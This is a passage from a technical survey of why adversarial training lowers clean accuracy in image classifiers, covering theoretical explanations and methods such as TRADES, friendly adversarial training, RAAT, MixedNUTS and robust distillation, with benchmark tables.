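Nakkiran's first example has n input values, each equal to the label y with probability 0.51 and to −y with probability 0.49. If n = 22,500, their sum has a mean of 450y and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250 and reverse its sign. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable here. But a nonlinear classifier that rounds each value to −1 or +1 before adding them undoes the attack completely and keeps its 99.87% accuracy.

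Among classifiers that add up some subset of the values without rounding, he proves that

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a constant that does not depend on n. As the clean error approaches 0, the robust error approaches 1. Someone who tried only these classifiers would find a strict trade-off and might blame the data.

Rounding easily fixes the first example, so Nakkiran gives a second that has no easy fix. The input consists of a string z of random bits and one extra value, ε·g(z). The label is g(z), where g is so hard to compute that any algorithm needs time exponential in the length of z to do noticeably better than guessing. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra value, but an attacker with budget ε can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z.

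There is some evidence that complexity helps with real images. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed under PGD training, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that robustness to PGD and other gradient attacks tends to improve as a model's function becomes more complex. However, one attack that uses only the model's scores sometimes gave the opposite result.

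A network too simple to be robust would fail under attack even on its own training images, and large networks do not. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. It classified 99.84% of its unaltered training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. Prach and Lampert obtained a similar result with networks whose robustness they could certify. They caution, rightly it seems, that this proves only that the networks have enough capacity for the present training set. A dataset many times as large might need larger networks.

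### Too few training images

A network that does well on its training images but badly on new ones usually needs more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem where one example is enough to train an accurate classifier but not a robust one. In this problem, inputs with label y are normally distributed around yθ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions.

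Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ = 5. A simple learning method multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights w of a linear classifier. With a single training example, the entries of w are 1 plus noise of size 5. On a new input, the noise in w mostly cancels in the sum w·x, so y(w·x) has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

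Under attack, the noise in the weights w adds up instead of cancelling. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which sums the magnitudes of the weights, noise included. With ε = 0.5 this reduction is about 20,000, twice the average margin, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, and robust accuracy rises to about 29% with four examples and above 99% with ten.

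After roughly σ² examples, the noise is about as small as the entries of θ and stops mattering. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, σ² can grow in proportion to √d while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) therefore state that robust learning requires on the order of √d examples. Prach and Lampert quote a more exact lower bound of ε²√d/log d examples.

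This explains why robust accuracy is low, but not directly why clean accuracy falls, since the robust classifier in this problem is also accurate on clean inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan et al., 2019) explains the fall with an example in which the correct output is a staircase, flat around each possible input but rising steadily overall. A standard estimator draws a nearly straight line through a few training points and is roughly right everywhere. A robust estimator has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the smooth curve that does this can be far off on steps that have no training points.

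The gap in clean error shrinks as the training set grows. Once the training points cover the whole staircase, the robust estimator is more accurate than the standard one. The extra points don't need true labels, because the standard estimator can label them well enough. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), proves that training on such labels removes the trade-off in linear regression.

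Experiments on real data partly support this explanation. Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with a fixed amount of computation, and certified robust accuracy rose by about five points each time the number of images doubled. But Tsipras and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy opened as the training set grew, at least up to the size of the standard datasets.

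### Image classes that lie far apart

If two classes overlapped within the perturbation budget, no classifier could classify both correctly under attack. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. An accurate and robust classifier needs this distance to be at least 2ε, so that the boxes of radius ε around the two images don't overlap.

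| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which contains only some of ImageNet's classes).

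They then prove that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every input under every perturbation of size up to r. It picks the class that contains the nearest possible input. A perturbation of this size leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its own class remains the nearest (at worst, tied). For CIFAR-10's training images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They object that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution lacks this separation, because its normal distributions have no outer limit and so overlap.

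The theorem is correct, but it concerns all possible inputs, whereas the table covers only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that images near another class must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. Their test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also pass it, even though no classifier for that distribution is both highly accurate and robust. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 30 times the distance of 0.12 that a budget of 0.06 requires. When inputs have thousands of values, even a large sample is so sparse that its points lie far apart whatever the distribution.

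In a small study of human accuracy by Bartoldson and colleagues, the attack changed what some of the pictures showed, which also suggests that some image classes lie within the attack's perturbation budget of each other.

Even if the separation is real, training may not find the classifier in the proof, which depends on every possible image of each class. Using only the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier instead. Prach and Lampert calculate that if inputs have d values between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust within an ℓ∞ margin of m, then 37·⌈1/m⌉^d training images are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% average robust accuracy at half that margin. For m = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that number is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros.

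A better training algorithm does not always help. Prach and Lampert prove that for any number of training examples n, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate linear one is easy to learn, but every algorithm's robust accuracy is below 51% on average. Their construction resembles Nakkiran's second example. For n = 50,000, each input has 22 values of +1 or −1 and one tiny value that reveals the label. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of the 22 values. The table has 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Once an attacker erases the tiny value, the algorithm has to guess the labels of the combinations it hasn't seen, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. The classes are still well separated, since any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the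 22 values.

Clean accuracy can also fall because adversarial training doesn't find a robust classifier even though one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial dataset with simple and complex features, where a classifier must use both kinds to be robust to larger perturbations. Such a classifier exists, but adversarial training with perturbations of that size produced networks with 50% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, the same as guessing between two classes.

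Yang and colleagues also attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training, particularly the large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the clean accuracy of their PGD-trained SVHN network from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Standard training reached 93.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so dropout recovered only a small part of the loss.

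### A general lower bound

The conflicts described so far occur in particular, invented distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, which first appeared in November 2024, derives a bound for any distribution and any predictor f. Write R(f) for the expected loss on clean inputs and R_ε(f) for the expected loss under attack. For regression with squared error, and for classification with the Kullback–Leibler loss (which equals cross-entropy when each label is certain),

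R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ ⅙ · max{ L_ε(f), E‖Y − Y′‖₁² }

L_ε(f) = E[ max over δ of ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖₁² ]

L_ε(f) measures how sharply the output can change within the budget. Y and Y′ are two labels drawn independently for the same input, so the other term measures how noisy the labels are.

If we count mistakes instead of measuring a loss, the sum of the clean and robust error rates is at least the share of inputs within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. The sum is also at least the probability that Y and Y′ differ.

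The bound is very general, but it constrains clean accuracy less than its name suggests. When an input is within ε of the decision boundary, the attacker can reach at least two predicted labels, and at least one of them is wrong. The robust error rate alone is therefore at least the share of such inputs, and the clean error rate could still be zero. A trade-off follows only if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, a further premise that Bahmani states openly. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, 99.87% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the averaging classifier's boundary. Yang and colleagues tried to determine whether every highly accurate classifier of photographs has its boundary so close to them.

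### How far the decision boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) puts an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy. The analysis covers two classes and classifiers of any complexity. The reference is the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest clean errors by assigning each point to the class that is more likely there.

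They assume that the density of each class is continuous everywhere and does not change abruptly near the Bayes classifier's boundary. The difference between the densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class, and A_ε the corresponding region for a classifier that minimises the robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, and for ε up to 1, the distance between the two regions is

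- at most C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners but is otherwise well behaved (locally Lipschitz),
- at most C₁ε if that boundary is also smooth in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm.

The theorem uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other, not the difference in clean accuracy. But the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so moving the boundary slightly adds few clean errors. The theorem therefore implies that the loss of clean accuracy becomes negligible as the budget goes to zero, if the classifier can be complex enough.

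The result is much less reassuring at the budgets people use. The constant C₁ can grow in proportion to the number of input values, so for images the limit may exceed the size of the whole input space. Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite datasets, but the number of samples must grow like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constants, the number of images required for a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 input values would have more than 6,900 digits.

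### A loss that remains with unlimited data

A theorem from the same month gives conditions under which the loss of clean accuracy never disappears. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied a simplified transformer that takes labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, and predicts its label without changing the model's weights. In every task the two classes are normally distributed around opposite means, μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The tasks differ only in how they rotate the inputs.

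The theorem assumes that μ is not zero and that the inputs vary in every direction. The ℓ2 budget must be smaller than the length of μ, and the loss must be smooth, strictly decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded first and second derivatives. The transformer must have at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the directions in which the class means differ.

Suppose there are infinitely many training tasks with infinitely many examples each, and adversarial training finds the lowest possible loss. If r = 1, the transformer's clean error is the lowest any classifier can achieve. If r is 2 or more and the budget is above zero, its clean error is higher by a fixed amount.

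An example with two features shows why. Their means are ±1 and ±0.4, and their variances are 1 and 0.04. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. The best robust classifier divides by the variance plus τ, which increases with the budget and is about 0.505 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
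|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean classifier | 1 and 10 | 98.7% | 49.6% |
| Best robust classifier | 0.66 and 0.73 | 92.0% | 75.2% |

The second feature is reliable because it varies little, but a small shift can overcome it, as with the faint principal components of CIFAR-10. If the two variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave every prediction unchanged. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a linear classifier can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy, but loses some accuracy when it defends others.

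Kumano's theorem concerns overlapping classes, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' work, so it does not show whether photographs behave the same way. He also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

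### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true at once. In Kumano's model, under somewhat different conditions, a standard predictor needs one labelled example to come within a fixed distance of its best possible error, while a robust one needs on the order of √d. So a shortage of data and a conflict in the data can both reduce accuracy in the same problem, and more examples would remove only part of the loss. The explanation based on fragile features is also compatible with nearly all the others. Standard training can easily reach high accuracy by using these features, and the explanations differ on what remains without them: weaker evidence, a function too complex for the network, or one that takes far more examples to learn.

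The real disagreement is over whether image classes overlap within the perturbation budget. Distances between the images in a dataset cannot settle this, for the reason given above.

A better test would be to train a standard and a robust network of the same design on the same images, then keep enlarging both the network and the dataset. The gap in clean accuracy should level off above zero if the data force a trade-off, and shrink towards zero if the cause is a shortage of capacity or data. Accuracy on the training images would help to tell these two shortages apart, because a network that is too simple does poorly on those images too. However, so does a network that the training algorithm has failed to optimise.

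Existing results provide only part of this test. Generated images greatly raised the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' robust transformer, which suggests that much of the loss in earlier models came from a shortage of data. But a standard network given the same images might also have improved.

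## Methods that reduce the loss of clean accuracy

Adding training images, real or generated, raises both clean and robust accuracy. Other methods aim to reduce the loss of clean accuracy without more images. Most change the training loss or the attack used in training, but one instead combines two trained networks.

### TRADES

The best-known of these methods is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by separating two kinds of failure. A classifier fails on an attacked image if it already misclassifies the unaltered version. It also fails if it classifies the unaltered version correctly but some perturbation within the budget changes the label. No image falls into both groups, so

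robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to change the prediction. The table splits the errors of two WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 into these two parts, using AutoAttack results from Croce and Hein.

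| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |

The TRADES network has 2.2 points more natural error and 11.3 points less boundary error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an extreme example in which the two errors conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

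Training cannot easily minimise a count of mistakes, because the count jumps as the weights change. TRADES therefore uses a smooth loss for each kind of error. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes it in the usual form, here with β for the weight:

loss = −ln p_y(x) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for x, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. The second term does not involve the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Its gradient is zero at the unaltered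 image, where the two lists are identical, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

Suppose training could produce either of two networks, with these outputs for one photograph of a cat.

| | Confident network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, ship: unaltered image | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Cat, dog, ship: attacked image | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 |
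| First term | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| Divergence | 0.373 | 0.021 |
| Loss with β = 1 | 0.478 | 0.532 |
| Loss with β = 6 | 2.340 | 0.638 |

At β = 1 the confident network has the lower loss, but at β = 6 the cautious network's loss is much lower. The two losses are equal at a β of about 1.15. PGD training computes the loss only on the attacked image, where both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.50, so both would have a loss of 0.693.

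### Moving along a curve or raising it

Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. These are four of the results.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, clean accuracy falls by 0.24 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. Between 1 and 5 it falls by 0.89 points per point gained, and between 4 and 5 by about 3.

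These pairs of accuracies form a curve, and changing β only moves the network along it. A method raises the curve if it improves one accuracy without lowering the other, for the same network, training images and attack. If one accuracy rises and the other falls, researchers have to check whether the old method could have reached the same point with a different setting.

TRADES does not reliably give a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than PGD training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two networks with each method on three datasets and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES matched or beat PGD training on both measures in only one of the six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES was 0.9 points more robust but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. TRADES had a much larger lead in the 2019 results. The lead was probably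 smaller in the 2026 study because it used the best weights from each run, which protects PGD training from robust overfitting.

A weak attack can also make a method look like an improvement when it only trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Five CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies of 90% to 93% were originally reported to have robust accuracies of 57% to 69%. When Croce and Hein retested them with AutoAttack, their robust accuracies fell to between 27% and 37%, roughly what the ResNet-18 above achieved with a very small β.

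### Stopping the attack early

PGD normally keeps raising the loss even after the network has misclassified the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that this makes training needlessly hard. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, 20 steps of PGD heavily mixed the two classes' representations in an inner layer. The representations overlapped much less when the attack stopped at the first misclassification.

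Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack τ steps after the first misclassification. If τ = 1 and the network first misclassifies an image at step 3, a 10-step attack ends at step 4. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs all 10 steps. In experiments, clean accuracy kept falling as τ increased, while robust accuracy stopped improving at a τ of about 2. FAT also saves computation, especially early in training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network.

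On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-32-10 trained with FAT had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD training. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added early stopping to TRADES with β = 6, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60% and robust accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. FAT also made it possible to train with larger perturbations. With a training budget of 16/255, the WideResNet-32-10 had 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% accuracy under PGD at the usual test budget of 8/255. FAT therefore seems to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but these tests did not include AutoAttack.

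### Protecting important pixels

Redgrave and Czajka (2025) later tested FAT with AutoAttack as a comparison for their own method, which they describe in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Their method, SIP-AT, starts from the idea that adversarial training destroys features that are fragile but useful. To preserve some of them, SIP-AT forbids the training attack to change the most important parts of each image. If M is a map with a 1 for every important value and a 0 elsewhere, the perturbation becomes

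δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

In tests, the attacker may change every value.

People can draw these maps, or an adversarially trained network can generate them. In the automatic version, M marks the smallest set of values that accounts for at least half of the total size of the network's gradient. The method therefore requires either human labour or an additional round of adversarial training.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, has photographs of 200 species.

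| Dataset and network | PGD training | FAT | SIP-AT, automatic maps | SIP-AT, human maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% / 28.40% | 79.54% / 22.97% | 82.34% / 35.10% | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.85% / 45.52% | 83.50% / 24.17% | 86.07% / 36.50% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% / 14.76% | 58.27% / 11.70% | 58.97% / 11.79% | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.39% / 17.23% | 63.02% / 15.49% | 63.93% / 13.00% | – |
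| Birds, ResNet-50 | 34.63% / 4.59% | 53.19% / 5.60% | 57.21% / 1.64% | 52.28% / 5.04% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 37.44% / 5.68% | 60.66% / 7.83% | 63.32% / 1.69% | 58.29% / 6.70% |

On the CIFAR datasets, FAT always had lower robust accuracy than PGD training. On the bird images, it improved both robust and clean accuracy, with clean accuracy rising by about 20 points. PGD training did very badly there, which fits the argument that an attack can be too strong for a network to learn from. But even the best robust accuracy there was below 8%.

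With automatic maps, SIP-AT improved both clean and robust accuracy only for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the baseline for that comparison is weak. Wang, Ye and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 beat SIP-AT on both measures, reaching 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy on the same dataset with the same budget. With human maps, SIP-AT improved both accuracies on the bird images, but FAT did better and needs no maps.

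SIP-AT compares better with PGD training when perturbations are smaller. For the WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of PGD training at a budget of 1/255, about equal at 2/255, and 3.3 points lower at 4/255. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations matter more because people don't notice them. When they asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered, the participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. This is a reason to care about small budgets where somebody checks the images, but many classifiers run on images that nobody checks.

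### Images near the decision boundary

Researchers have disagreed about how to treat training images that the network only just classifies correctly. Some methods, such as GAIRAT and MAIL, give these images more weight, while others, such as MMA, weaken the attack on them. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, all three have robust accuracies between 37% and 40% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.89% for PGD training with weight averaging. However, MMA has the highest clean accuracy in the comparison, at 85.50%.

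Wang, Ye and colleagues called an image a boundary image if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make the network misclassify it. When they varied the strength of the training attack on these images alone, robust accuracy hardly changed, but clean accuracy did. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), therefore uses a weaker attack of fixed strength on boundary images.

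RAAT also adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT takes two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The term trains the network so that its output for this blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change gradually with the input, as long as the label stays the same. Attacking two copies of each image takes extra computation.

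Cons-AT, an earlier method, also attacks two copies of each image, but trains the network to give similar outputs for both. The table again lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
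| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy in five of the six comparisons with PGD training, and in the sixth it lost only 0.06 points of clean accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that RAAT improves the trade-off between the two, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of such a network by about 10 points. Cons-AT achieved much of the same gain, and for the ResNet-18 the differences between Cons-AT and RAAT are about as large as the variation between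 runs.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Both accuracies also rose on CIFAR-100. Their claim to beat nine other methods on CIFAR-100 is weaker, because they rank the methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. A method can raise that average just by trading some of one accuracy for a larger gain in the other. RAAT ranks first with 58.53% clean and 25.65% robust accuracy, but ADR has higher robust accuracy, at 26.42%, and lower clean accuracy, at 56.54%.

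### Mixing a robust classifier with a standard one

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine a robust network and a standard one without training either of them further. The mixture's probabilities are

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

with α at least one half. MixedNUTS first rounds the standard network's output to 1 for its chosen label and 0 for all others. If the two networks disagree, the mixture follows the robust one only when that network's preferred label leads the standard network's choice by at least (1 − α)/α.

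With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. Suppose the robust network mistakes an unaltered cat for a dog, with probabilities of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat". The lead is 0.05, so the mixture gives the standard network's correct answer. Suppose instead that an attacker makes the standard network answer "dog", but the robust network gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.10. The lead is 0.70, so the mixture answers "cat".

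This works because robust networks tend to be more confident in their correct answers, even under attack, than in their wrong answers on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in robust networks of many designs. MixedNUTS strengthens it by transforming the robust network's scores. It standardises the scores for each image, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that large gaps between the top score and the others grow and small gaps shrink. The transformation almost always preserves the order of the labels.

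A search over 512 combinations sets the transformation's three parameters and α in less than ten seconds on a laptop. The search follows a single attack on 1,000 images, which takes about an hour on one graphics card for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. An operator can later choose a different balance between clean and robust accuracy by repeating only the search.

Rounding the standard network's output leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to follow the gradient of a smooth substitute. They also let this gradient partly bypass the transformation, which lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Square Attack then found no further failures.

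The table gives clean and robust accuracy under this adaptive attack. The standard networks have 0% robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard network, clean | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Robust accuracy falls by about one point each time, so these results alone don't prove that MixedNUTS raises the curve. But the tradeoff is far better than choosing between the two networks at random would give. On CIFAR-10, choosing the standard network often enough to reach the same 95.19% clean accuracy would leave only about 45% robust accuracy if the attacker always fooled that network. The break-even formula from the section on clean accuracy shows that MixedNUTS makes fewer errors than the robust network alone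 unless attackers perturb more than about 59% of the images on CIFAR-10, or 90% on CIFAR-100.

The standard networks were trained on large outside datasets, which accounts for some of the gain. In a fairer test, Bai and colleagues used only TRADES networks of one design, WideResNet-34-10, and mixed the network trained with β = 0 (standard training) with the one trained with β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixtures balanced clean and robust accuracy better than single networks trained with intermediate values of β. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than a single WideResNet-34-10, although its training schedule may not have suited its size. This is the clearest case of a method improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

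Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with a clean-accuracy gap of 4.27 points to the best standard model, the smallest on VanillaBench's main CIFAR-10 list. But that figure corresponds to the 95.23% clean accuracy that Bai and colleagues report for adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture. The gap for MixedNUTS is 4.31 points. Adaptive smoothing requires training an additional network to control the mixing, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 68.06%, lower than that of MixedNUTS.

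The main drawback of MixedNUTS is that every image has to pass through two networks. Compared with the robust network alone, the mixture takes about 25% more computation on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet, and it has nearly twice as many parameters. A single network can avoid these increases by learning from both a standard and a robust teacher.

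## The adversarially trained model as teacher of another classifier

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to replace a large network with one small enough for a phone. Adversarially trained networks are appealing teachers because robustness takes a large network and a lot of computation, and a small network gains less from adversarial training alone. However, robustness passes from teacher to student much less reliably than accuracy does, and some of the most robust teachers produce the least robust students.

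### Soft labels and temperature

The labels in a dataset are hard labels, which give one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label is the teacher's whole list of probabilities for an image. It can carry information that the hard label lacks, for instance that a particular cat looks more like a dog than like a ship.

A well-trained teacher often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which hides this information. Distillation therefore usually divides the teacher's and student's scores by a temperature t before turning them into probabilities. The table shows the effect on scores of 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for "ship".

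| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.115 |
| 30 | 0.374 | 0.339 | 0.287 |

The usual loss is

loss = α · t² · KL( T_t(x) ‖ S_t(x) ) + (1 − α) · CE( S_t(x), y )

T_t(x) and S_t(x) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature t, and KL is the same divergence as in TRADES. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Only the student's weights change.

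### Matching a robust teacher on unaltered images

Distilling a robust teacher takes the least compute when the student is trained to match the teacher on unaltered images only, because this needs no attacks during training. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, this way in about 5 hours, compared with 41 hours for adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

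| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.75% / 0.0% | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.60% / 21.69% |

The small robust teacher passed on most of its robustness to its student, but the large PGD-trained teacher passed on almost none. The large teacher's student seems to have learned little beyond the true labels, since its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than its teacher's and nearly as high as that of the standard network's student. Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly even in adversarial training, so their outputs on those images may contain little information beyond the labels.

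Adding the true labels to the loss also sharply lowers the student's robust accuracy. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving the labels 1% of the weight lowered it from 38.21% to 28.36%, and 5% lowered it to 9.65%.

Two networks can agree on an image and still respond very differently to small changes in it. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 1 in both networks, and an attack with a budget of ε lowers that lead by 10ε in the teacher and 50ε in the student. At ε = 8/255, the teacher's lead falls to 0.69 and its answer stays the same, while the student's falls to −0.57 and its answer changes. Matching their outputs on the unaltered image would not reveal this difference.

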